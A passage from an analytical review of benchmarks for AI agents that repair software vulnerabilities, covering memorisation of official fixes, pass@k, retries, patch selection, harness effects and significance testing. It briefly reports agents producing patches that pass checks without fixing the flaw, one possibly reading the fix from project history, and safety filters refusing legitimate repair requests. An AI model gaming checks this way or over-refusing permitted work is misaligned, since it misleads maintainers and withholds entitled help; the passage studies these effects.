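The study used the 300 tasks of SEC-bench. Each model worked once on its own, with only the vulnerable piece of code in front of it, and once as an agent with the whole project, the exploit and the means to test its patch:

| Model | Above 0.75 on its own | Above 0.75 as an agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
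| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |
| Average | 11% | 25% | |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the surrounding code, which may help the model recall the fix. There are at least two other possible explanations. Agents can test and correct their patches, so more of their patches work, and working patches tend to resemble each other. An agent might also have read the fix rather than remembered it, since SEC-bench leaves the project's history in the container.

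Many flaws also have only one or two natural repairs, so a patch can resemble the official fix without coming from memory. If a program reads past the end of a list because it never checks the length, most programmers would add a length check, and their patches would look much alike. To separate memory from ordinary competence, we would need to know how similar capable programmers' patches are when they have never seen the official fix. Without that comparison, 25% is better read as a rough upper estimate of close copying than as the share of patches that came from memory.

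A low score doesn't rule out memory either, because a model may remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, as Wu, He and colleagues point out. *AgenticRepair* (2026), a paper on a repair tool, reports that none of the tool's 298 patches for SEC-bench exactly matched the official fix. Of all the lines changed in either the tool's patch or the official fix, only about 12% on average appeared in both. The paper concludes that the tool wrote new repairs. But this measure treats two lines as different even if they differ only in the name of one variable, so it would miss the resemblance in the OpenEXR example.

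Le and colleagues give a better argument that memory is not the main explanation. A model that recalled official fixes exactly would also pass the developers' tests, but in their experiments many of the patches that stopped the exploit failed those tests, even with the newest model. Memory may still have helped with some of the patches that passed.

### Flaws with no fix to remember

The simplest remedy is to use vulnerabilities that are newer than the model. giovannigatti chose CVEs from late 2025 and early 2026, and 16 of his 20 became public after March 2026. He admits that this isn't a complete safeguard. Developers usually publish the repaired code before the advisory, sometimes months before, so the fix may be in the training data even if the advisory isn't. The protection also wears off as new models are trained on more recent data, so a benchmark of this kind needs a constant supply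 of new cases, which LiveCVEBench is intended to provide.

Testers can also invent vulnerabilities. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, most of the 63 vulnerabilities were written by hand and modelled on old ones, according to the *SoK* review. Shen and colleagues object that this takes too much expert labour to do at scale.

Each of the 250 tasks in CWE-bench uses a project that once had a real CVE. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked that the old official patch fails each task's test, so a model that repeats the patch gets no credit. They published 100 tasks and kept 150 secret. The 11 agents they tested scored similarly on both sets, with an average gap of 2.7 points. A small gap was expected in November 2026, because the public tasks had only just come out and no model could have trained on them. The comparison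 will become more useful later, because a model that does much better on the public tasks than on the secret ones has probably seen the answers.

An invented flaw may be easier or harder to spot than one that a programmer made by accident. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem in PatchBench by moving real flaws into newer code:

1. They reverse the official fix, which gives them a change that puts the flaw back.
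2. They look for the newest version of the project that still accepts this change. The program must build, the exploit must cause the same error as before, and the official fix must still stop it. They try a version in the middle of the project's history and continue in the newer half if it works and in the older half if it doesn't, so even 1,000 versions take only about ten tries.
3. They rewrite the code around the flaw without changing what it does. They rename variables, restructure loops and swap the order of statements, for example, or move a condition into a function of its own.
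4. They write a new reference patch by hand, since the old official fix no longer fits.

On these tasks, the share of patches above the 0.75 threshold fell to 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands. This drop doesn't prove that the earlier 25% came from memory, because PatchBench contains only flaws that developers fixed somewhere other than where the crash occurred, and agents often patch these in the wrong place. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different code from the reference patch. A fair test would compare patches for the same flaws before and after the move.

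Transplanting stops an agent from repeating an old patch word for word, but a model can still remember that the mistake was in the compiler, for example, and look there first. Transplanting also won't protect PatchBench forever, because future models may train on the published tasks, but researchers can apply the same procedure to new flaws.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol could repeat the official fixes on SEC-bench but no longer on PatchBench, yet it stopped the original exploit about as often on both (97.3% and 97.2%, respectively). The two sets contain different flaws, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that current agents don't need to remember the official fix to stop a known exploit.

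## What changes when an agent gets several attempts?

If an agent's first patch fails, testers can count the task as a failure or let the agent try again. More attempts almost always raise the success rate, so two scores are comparable only if the agents had the same opportunities to retry. Even two tests that allow "up to three attempts" can be quite different.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on patching 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. The best agents patched 90% of them when given up to three attempts. Each run allowed only one submission, so the attempts seem to have been separate runs, with a flaw counting as patched if any run succeeded. If all the flaws were equally hard, an agent that succeeded in 54% of its runs would patch 90% of them within three runs. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) also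 allowed up to three attempts, but its agents saw the error messages from each failed patch before trying again.

"Several attempts" can mean at least four designs:

| Design | What the agent gets | What the success rate means |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | Several fresh starts, with no knowledge of earlier tries | Share of tasks with at least one passing patch |
| Retries after feedback | The errors from its failed patch and another try | Share of tasks in which a patch passes before the tries run out |
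| Larger budget | More time, money or steps in a single run | Share of tasks in which the one final patch passes |
| Choice among candidates | Several finished patches, of which a person or program submits one | Share of tasks in which the chosen patch passes |

The amount of work in a single attempt also varies widely. Shen and colleagues normally stop an agent on PatchBench once it has spent $5. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), a paper on a repair tool called EvoRepair, sets the limit at 100 steps or $3 per vulnerability, but the tool keeps starting new turns until one produces no new repair. *EviRepair* (2026), a paper on another tool, allows five hours per task.

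### Independent samples and pass@k

The usual measure for independent samples is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the benchmark's checks. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested an early OpenAI model, also called Codex, on 164 short programming exercises. The model solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

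The obvious way to measure pass@3 is to make three attempts at each task and see whether any of them passes, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues make more attempts than they need and calculate how often a random selection of k would contain a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts at a task, $c$ is the number that passed, and $k$ is the number of attempts we want to know about, which can't be larger than $n$. The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts that all failed.

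Suppose that an agent makes 20 attempts at one vulnerability and 5 of them pass. (1Password, which makes a password manager, also took 20 samples per condition in its study of vulnerability repair.) For three attempts,

$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - \frac{\binom{15}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = 1 - \frac{455}{1140} \approx 0.60$$

The agent has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, against 25% with a single attempt. A simpler formula, $1-(1-0.25)^3$, gives 58%. It assumes that each attempt is put back before the next is drawn, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues show that its estimates are biased.

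Testers have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. An agent with an average success rate of 25% may have a 25% chance on every task, in which case three attempts would solve more than half of them. Or it may always solve a quarter of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Real results lie in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model that solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The model actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

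The best settings for one attempt can also differ from the best settings for many. Temperature, for example, controls how much a language model's answers vary. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, since varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. A pass@1 and a pass@100 from the same paper may therefore have been measured with different settings.

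The main problem with pass@k is that somebody still has to find the patch that passed. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle that already knows the test results pick the best attempt. A version of their model with extra training solved 37.7% of the exercises with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick one, but 44.5% when they picked the one in which the model had the most confidence. A maintainer with ten patches for a new flaw can run the exploit and the old tests on all of them, but has no developer's test or reference patch to help choose among those that pass.

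### Why retries against an imperfect check mislead

Suppose the agent stops as soon as a patch passes the available check, and the check sometimes accepts wrong patches. As an illustration, assume that attempts are independent and that each one is right 50% of the time, wrong but accepted 20% of the time, and rejected 30% of the time. The agent tries again only after a rejection.

| After | Accepted | Right | Wrong but accepted | Still no patch |
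|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 70% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Two tries | 91% | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| Three tries | 97% | 70% | 28% | 3% |

With three tries, the agent appears to repair nearly every vulnerability, but only 70% have a correct patch. Retrying produces more correct patches, but also more incorrect ones that look like repairs. Among vulnerabilities without a correct patch, the share that look repaired rises from 40% after one try (20 out of 50) to 91% after three (27.8 out of 30.5).

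Iyengar gives a general formula for this situation. If $a$ is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a right patch after $N$ tries is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $s = 0.7$, the share of right patches cannot exceed $0.5/0.7$, or 71%, however many tries the agent gets. A better check raises this limit. If the check accepted only half as many wrong patches, three tries would give 78% right patches and 16% wrong ones.

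The illustration is too kind to retries in one respect, because real vulnerabilities differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them are easy and half are hard, with the same averages as before:

| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, easy half | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| One try, hard half | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| One try, all | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Three tries, all | 57% | 35% | 8% |

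The result with one try is the same as before, but allowing three tries now adds only 7 percentage points of correct patches and 15 points of incorrect ones. The agent solves nearly all the easy cases on the first try, so the later tries go almost entirely to the hard ones. About three quarters of the patches that pass for the first time on the third try are incorrect.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in small programming exercises. They let models retry until a solution passed the standard tests, then checked it with a much larger set. The share of wrong solutions rose with the number of tries, steeply for some models and slowly for others. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts found more errors among answers that had passed an automatic check only after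 many attempts. Neither study tested vulnerability repair, but the effect needs only an imperfect check and tasks of unequal difficulty, which vulnerability benchmarks also have.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing were free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. They note that the penalty may be especially high in security, where attackers can exploit a remaining bug.

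Once an agent gets feedback, its attempts are no longer independent. Learning that a patch doesn't compile helps the agent fix it. If the agent learns that the exploit still works, it may find the cause, or it may only add a guard that blocks this exploit. One safeguard is to withhold some checks while the agent revises. *SoK*, the review of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, reports that most of the finalists' systems used only some of their exploits while revising a patch, to save time, and tested it against more before submitting it. This caught some incomplete fixes.

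### Team Atlanta's test of ten agents

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a repair system. Georgia Tech members of Team Atlanta, which won the final, later used 63 crashes from the competition to test general coding agents. The crashes come from synthetic flaws that the organisers inserted into 24 real projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java.

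Team Atlanta tested ten configurations, all with the versions current in February 2026:

- Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6
- Codex with GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex
- Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 3 Pro
- GitHub's Copilot with each of these five models

Each agent ran with its default settings and received the project's code, the crash log and the input that caused the crash. After each attempt, the harness applied the patch, compiled the program, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

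The researchers then went through all 630 patches by hand, and cross-checked 456 of them. They counted a patch as semantically incorrect if it passed the automatic checks without correctly fixing the vulnerability, for instance because it stopped the crash but changed what the program does. For comparison, they used the result for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that *SoK* reports for the same 63 vulnerabilities:

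| | 2025 baseline | Weakest in 2026 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches, out of 63 | 33 (52%) | about 36 (57%) | about 45 (71%) |
| Correct share of the patches that passed the checks | 62% | about 60% | about 80% |

These figures imply that the best configurations passed the automatic checks on about 56 crashes and the weakest on about 60. The numbers are rounded, so the difference may not be real, but ranking by these checks alone might well have put the weakest configuration ahead of the best.

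The 2025 agent had more chances than the 2026 configurations, although Team Atlanta calls the 2025 result a direct baseline because the setting was the same. In *SoK*, Claude Code had three separate runs at each vulnerability, with up to three patches per run, and its total of 33 combines the successes from all three runs. The 2026 configurations had one run each, so the real improvement is probably larger than 12 vulnerabilities.

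Each configuration ran only once because the review took so much work. In *SoK*, the baseline alone used about $120 of model time and a person-week of expert checking. Team Atlanta found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program, with a clear improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Copilot also did better than Claude Code when both used Opus 4.6, and better than Codex when both used GPT-5.3 Codex. But the differences between agent programs were typically only a few patches, so another run could reverse them.

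The review found 145 incorrect patches that had passed every automatic check. Some had more than one fault, so the counts add up to more than 145:

| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A needed check also made the function return early and skip later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | The patch enlarged a buffer and left the miscalculation that overflowed it |
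| Guard incomplete or too weak | 28 | A new size limit still allowed huge memory allocations |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | The patch relied on a packet length that an attacker controls |
| Unsuitable security measure | 15 | The patch restricted a dangerous lookup feature in a variant of a Log4j flaw, where the correct fix was to disable it |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch was reasonable but imperfect |

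The most common fault was broken behaviour, even though all these patches had passed the project's own tests. Retrying can't fix such a patch, because the agent gets no error message and stops.

The 145 incorrect patches were also clustered in 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. If they had been spread at random, about five vulnerabilities would have had none, rather than 29. Some of those 29 may have been too hard for any patch to pass the checks. Even so, the clustering suggests that when one agent patches a vulnerability incorrectly, others often do too, so another attempt helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

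### Choosing one patch from several

Team Atlanta next tested whether a model could pick out the correct patches. For each vulnerability, the researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex, running in Copilot, between three and ten patches from different configurations, all of which had passed the automatic checks. They told the model that some might still be wrong and asked it to choose the one most likely to be correct. They had already reviewed every patch, so they could grade its choices.

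On vulnerabilities with at least one incorrect patch, the chosen patches beat those of every single configuration at six of the eight group sizes and equalled the best configuration's at the other two, seven and eight candidates. Across all vulnerabilities, the chosen patches did at least as well as those of the best single configuration. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows in advance which configuration will be best.

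Choosing from three candidate patches gave the best results on average. One trial with eight candidates did better by one patch, but larger groups did not reliably improve results and cost more. Team Atlanta's explanation is that a patch that only suppresses the crash looks worse next to one that repairs the cause. That seems plausible, but the comparison helps only if the group contains a correct patch. The selector was also one of the ten configurations, so it may sometimes have judged its own patches.

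*ExploreRepair* combines patches instead of choosing one. Three agents work separately on the same vulnerability: one maps how the parts of the code connect, another works out what the developers intended, and the third writes its own exploit test. Two further agents each build a new patch, one from the findings and the other from the three patches, and a last agent turns these two into the final version. None of them sees the benchmark's exploit test or its results. On 169 vulnerabilities from PatchEval, graded with an exploit test and the project's tests, the results were:

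| Vulnerabilities repaired | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| By the best of the three agents | 61 (36.1%) | 101 (59.8%) |
| By at least one of the three | 69 (40.8%) | 122 (72.2%) |
| By the combined patch | 67 (39.6%) | 121 (71.6%) |

The middle row resembles pass@3, since picking the right patch each time would require the hidden test results. The combined patch came close to that row's total without those results because new repairs offset most of the ones it lost. With DeepSeek, it repaired 11 vulnerabilities that all three agents had missed but ended one repair short of the middle row, so it must have lost 12 that at least one agent had repaired. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it gained three and lost five.

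A single agent with all three methods repaired 30.8% and 53.3% of vulnerabilities, less than the best specialised agent. Starting several separate runs therefore seems to help more than giving one run extra tools. But the full system uses six agents per vulnerability, so some of its advantage over a single agent may come from the additional work.

The AI Cyber Challenge lowered teams' scores for inaccurate submissions, which gave them a reason to be selective. Team Atlanta's system ran up to eight patching agents and stopped at the first patch that passed its checks. Another team's system kept all its candidates and ranked them before submitting any. It also ran a fuzzer on the patched program for five minutes. According to *SoK*, 84% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches were correct, compared with 100% of the other team's. But the other team earned less than a third as many points for patches,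 partly because of technical faults. Only 32% of the third-placed team's patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. Without its accuracy penalty, that team would have come second.

### A larger budget for one run

An agent may also fail because it runs out of money or time. Shen and colleagues tested this on PatchBench by raising the limit for three agents from $5 to $25 per task and recording the state of each patch at every $5:

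| Agent | Solved with $5 | Highest rate up to $25 | Ran out of money at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% | 8.9% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% | 5.6% |

Codex reached 61.5% at $15 and did not improve with another $10. Out of 213 tasks, the larger budget added about five repairs for Codex, three for Claude Code and five for OpenHands.

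The gains were small because, as the last column shows, the agents stopped by themselves before reaching the lower limit on more than nine tasks in ten, so a higher limit made no difference there. They could run the supplied exploit as often as they liked, but not the hidden checks. An agent whose patch blocked that exploit therefore had little reason to spend more, even if the patch was wrong. The experiment shows that $5 was usually enough for these agents to finish, but not what they could do with $25 if they learned that their patch was still faulty.

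Time limits matter more when a project is slow to build. Team Atlanta's competition system allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability. For one flaw in Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, building the software took most of that time. When the researchers ran one of the system's agents separately, it could patch the flaw.

On PatchBench, running different agents solved more tasks than giving one agent more money. Together, the 11 agents solved 146 of the 213 tasks, about 15 more than Codex solved with $25. As with pass@k, reaching that total in practice requires someone who can tell which agent's patch is right.

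## How do repair rates compare across models and repositories?

PatchBench offers the clearest comparison of agents so far because Shen and colleagues graded every patch at three levels. All 11 agents worked on the same 213 tasks from 32 projects. A patch passes the lowest level if it stops the supplied exploit, and the middle level if it also stops all the related crashing inputs. A task counts as solved only if the patch also preserves the program's behaviour.

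| Agent | Stops the supplied exploit | Stops all crashing inputs | Also preserves behaviour (solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
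| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the repair systems of the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge.

The same three agents lead at every level and the same two come last, but the order in between changes. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth for stopping the supplied exploit, sixth for stopping all crashing inputs and eighth for solved tasks. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands stopped the supplied exploit on 39 fewer tasks than with GPT-5 but solved four more.

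A low score can also come from different kinds of failure. Among patches that stopped the supplied exploit, 61% of Codex's and 44% of those from OpenHands with GPT-5 solved the task. RoboDuck had the highest share, 64%, but came last overall. It leaves many tasks unpatched because it ends a run without a patch if the patch won't apply or the model isn't confident enough. The tasks it patched were probably mostly the easier ones, but a maintainer who has to read every patch may care about this share as much as the overall rate.

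Codex scored 59.2% on PatchBench and 97.3% on SEC-bench. It stopped the supplied exploit as often on both, so PatchBench's extra checks account for almost the entire difference. These checks would probably reject fewer patches on SEC-bench, where most of the official fixes are in functions that the crash report names.

Of the 213 PatchBench tasks, 67 (31%) were solved by no agent, even when three of the agents could spend $25 per task. Most failed patches compiled and stopped the supplied exploit. Among these patches, incomplete guards near the crash caused about half of the failures for Codex, 47 of 87 for Claude Code, and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

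Some of the 67 tasks may have checks that reject good patches. Shen and colleagues found no false alarms among the Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, but they don't report a similar review of patches that failed a project test. They also don't break the 67 tasks down by project or type of weakness.

### What each study counts as solved

Rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the papers define success differently:

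| Study | Tasks | What the agent learns about the flaw | When a task counts as solved | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, November 2025 | 230 from PatchEval | A description, and in an easier version the faulty function | The exploit test and the project's tests pass | 18.7%, or 23.0% with the function |
| *AgenticRepair*, July 2026 | 300 from SEC-bench | A description, the exploit and a sanitizer report | The exploit triggers no sanitizer error and the program exits normally | 73.3% |
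| Shen and colleagues, September 2026 | 213 from PatchBench | The exploit and a sanitizer report | All crashing inputs fail and behaviour matches the reference version | 59.2% |
| *EviRepair*, October 2026 | 230 from PatchEval | A description | The benchmark's hidden tests pass | 89.1% |
| *EviRepair*, October 2026 | 300 from SEC-bench | A description and a sanitizer report | The exploit triggers no sanitizer error and the program exits as expected | 96.3% |
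| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, November 2026 | 250 from CWE-bench | Only who might attack the system and how | The exploits fail and the function tests pass | 67.1% |

Iranmanesh and colleagues report 85%, but this is the average share of exploits stopped, not the share of vulnerabilities repaired, so partial repairs count towards it. Their system stopped an average of 62.5% of the exploits that get past the official fix.

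Even on one benchmark, a small change in the rules can matter a great deal. SEC-bench has three modes, which differ in how they treat the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means that everything went well. The generous mode ignores the exit code, the medium mode requires the value that the benchmark expects, and the strict mode requires zero. *AgenticRepair* reports results for all three on the 200 SEC-bench tasks that come from CVEs:

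| System | Generous | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRepair with GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| The same with one agent instead of four | 56.0% | 55.0% | 30.5% |
| AgenticRepair with GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| AgenticRepair with GPT-5-nano | 19.0% | 18.5% | 10.0% |

The tool AgenticRepair uses three agents to examine the code's structure, run-time behaviour and history, and a fourth to write the patch. Its developers consider the strict mode the most reliable, and from its results they conclude that using one agent instead of four lowers the repair rate by 44.5 percentage points. In the medium mode, the drop is 25 points.

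The medium mode is the better measure here, because the strict mode rejects good repairs that make the program refuse a malicious file with an error code. In 22 of the tool's 80 failures on the full benchmark, the program ended with an error that the strict rules don't allow, such as a parsing error. Some of those repairs may have been sound. In another 53 failures, the patch file was corrupt and couldn't be applied, so the repair couldn't be tested. If all 53 had been correct, the tool would have scored 91% rather than 73%.

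### Models and harnesses

Four of the PatchBench entries used GPT-5.6 Sol as their only model, and their results ranged from 29.6% for RoboDuck to 59.2% for Codex, so the harness alone can make a difference of about 30 points. Buttercup produced no patch in almost a quarter of its tasks because its search component couldn't find the relevant code. Atlantis had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and a total budget of $20 per task, compared with $5 for most of the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that its design limits the newer models. For example, one component restricts each patch to a single function, which may have helped the weaker models of 2025.

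Among general coding agents, the differences were smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well in OpenHands as in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate was nine percentage points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Within OpenHands, each company's stronger model outperformed its weaker one, by 10 points for Anthropic, 13 for Google and 16 for OpenAI. That fits Team Atlanta's finding that the choice of model matters more than the choice of agent program.

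*EviRepair* gives more reason to take the harness seriously. It compares three models in three harnesses, with five hours per task in each:

| Model | Benchmark | Codex | OpenCode | EviRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | PatchEval | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | PatchEval | 67.4% | 60.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | PatchEval | 64.3% | 67.0% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | SEC-bench | 73.0% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
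| GLM-5.2 | SEC-bench | 62.0% | 77.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SEC-bench | 52.7% | 82.7% | 89.0% |

In EviRepair, separate agents work out how an attacker's input reaches the flaw, reproduce the failure, and list which inputs the program must refuse and which it must still accept. A reviewing agent checks that their findings agree before another agent writes the patch. This process helped the smallest model, Qwen3.8-27B, do better on both PatchEval and SEC-bench than the larger GLM-5.2 did in either general harness. However, the paper's abstract overstates the average relative improvements, giving 16% on PatchEval and 40% on SEC-bench, while averaging the six comparisons for each benchmark gives about 12% and 31%.

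Codex did much worse here than in the PatchBench study, where it scored 97.3% on SEC-bench with OpenAI's own model. Some of the difference is due to the models, but the same models scored 15 to 30 percentage points higher on SEC-bench with OpenCode. Codex may work best with OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues saw a more extreme mismatch in 2025, when Claude Code with DeepSeek-R1 repaired only 6 of 230 vulnerabilities and ran past the 30-minute limit in 218 of the 224 failures. A model's low score in another company's harness is therefore weak evidence about the model itself.

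PatchEval also shows how quickly results have changed. In November 2025, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among agents that weren't told where the flaw was, repairing 43 of 230 vulnerabilities (18.7%). When Wei and colleagues named the faulty functions, SWE-agent with the same model repaired 53. When they let agents see the test results and revise their patches over five rounds, OpenHands repaired 82 without the location and 129 with it, although the same tests were used to grade the patches. Less than a year later, OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 202 of the 230 without seeing the hidden tests.

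The setup can matter almost as much as a year of progress, though. In *ExploreRepair*, a single agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 53.3% of 169 PatchEval vulnerabilities. OpenCode failed on only 28 of the full 230, so it repaired at least 141 (83%) of those 169. The gap must therefore come from the agent, its limits or the grading, not the choice of vulnerabilities. It is larger than most gaps between models within either paper.

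### The newest models

The newest models in these studies are on CWE-bench, where the flaws are planted and the agents also have to find them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent four independent attempts per task, with an hour for each:

| Model | Harness | Average success per attempt | At least one success in four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
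| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7% | 71.2% | $2.97 |
| Hy4 Preview | OpenCode | 47.3% | 64.4% | $0.43 |
| Mistral Large 4 | OpenCode | 45.6% | 60.4% | $0.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 45.4% | 64.8% | $2.06 |
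| Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 45.3% | 64.0% | $0.96 |
| GLM 5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

The top four models are within three points of each other. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about seven points behind them, but four attempts with it cost only 16 cents in total. Each model ran in only one harness, so the table can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, but failed all four on 68. Refusals may explain some of the failures, because CWE-bench counts an attempt as failed if the model developer's safety filter blocks the request. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra might misclassify a request to find and patch a vulnerability as an attempted attack. A filter that blocks one attempt at a task could well block all four. The published success rates don't distinguish refusals from bad patches, so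 they may understate Astra's ability to repair vulnerabilities when its requests aren't blocked.

Anthropic's strongest models raise a similar problem, because a repair score for Claude Fable 5 could partly reflect another model's work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the company's filters stopped some test prompts from reaching Fable 5. In Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and testers could tell only by searching the logs. Through the API, the same prompts were refused unless the tester had set up Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

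None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models they tested on disclosed vulnerabilities include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber evaluations. But several of those evaluations, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure attacking ability rather than repair.

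### How large does a gap have to be?

A success rate on 213 tasks is only an estimate of how an agent would do on similar tasks. If $p$ is the rate and $n$ the number of tasks, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol has a repair rate of 58.2% on 213 tasks, with a 95% margin of error of 6.6 percentage points. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 65%, and the top three agents on PatchBench all score within that range.

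Checking whether two margins overlap is a poor way to compare agents that worked on the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both agents' scores fall, but that tells us nothing about which agent is better. McNemar's test gets around this by using only the tasks on which exactly one of the two succeeded. Call the number that only the first agent solved $b$ and the number that only the second solved $c$. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and $b$ and $c$ should be close. The test statistic is

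$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

On CWE-bench, for example, given four attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. McNemar's statistic is therefore $(33-17)^2/(33+17) = 5.12$. By an exact calculation, two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would have given about 9%, so pairing the results by task makes the test more sensitive.

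Even so, 3% isn't strong evidence here. The four leading models form six pairs, and the more pairs we compare, the more likely one difference will look significant by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which would require a result below 0.8%.

Many papers don't publish $b$ and $c$, but the size of the lead can still settle the matter. The strongest possible evidence for an agent that leads by $d$ tasks is that it solved everything the other did and $d$ more. The chance of such a one-sided result is $2 \times 0.5^d$, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. A lead of five tasks or fewer can therefore never reach the 5% threshold, however large the benchmark. Several published differences are this small:

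- On PatchBench, Codex solved 126 tasks, OpenHands with the same model 124, and Claude Code 121.
- With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on PatchEval, EviRepair solved 205 tasks and OpenCode 202.
- AgenticRepair solved 150 of the 200 CVE tasks. Without the code's structure it solved 147, without the behaviour at run time 149, and without the project history 146.

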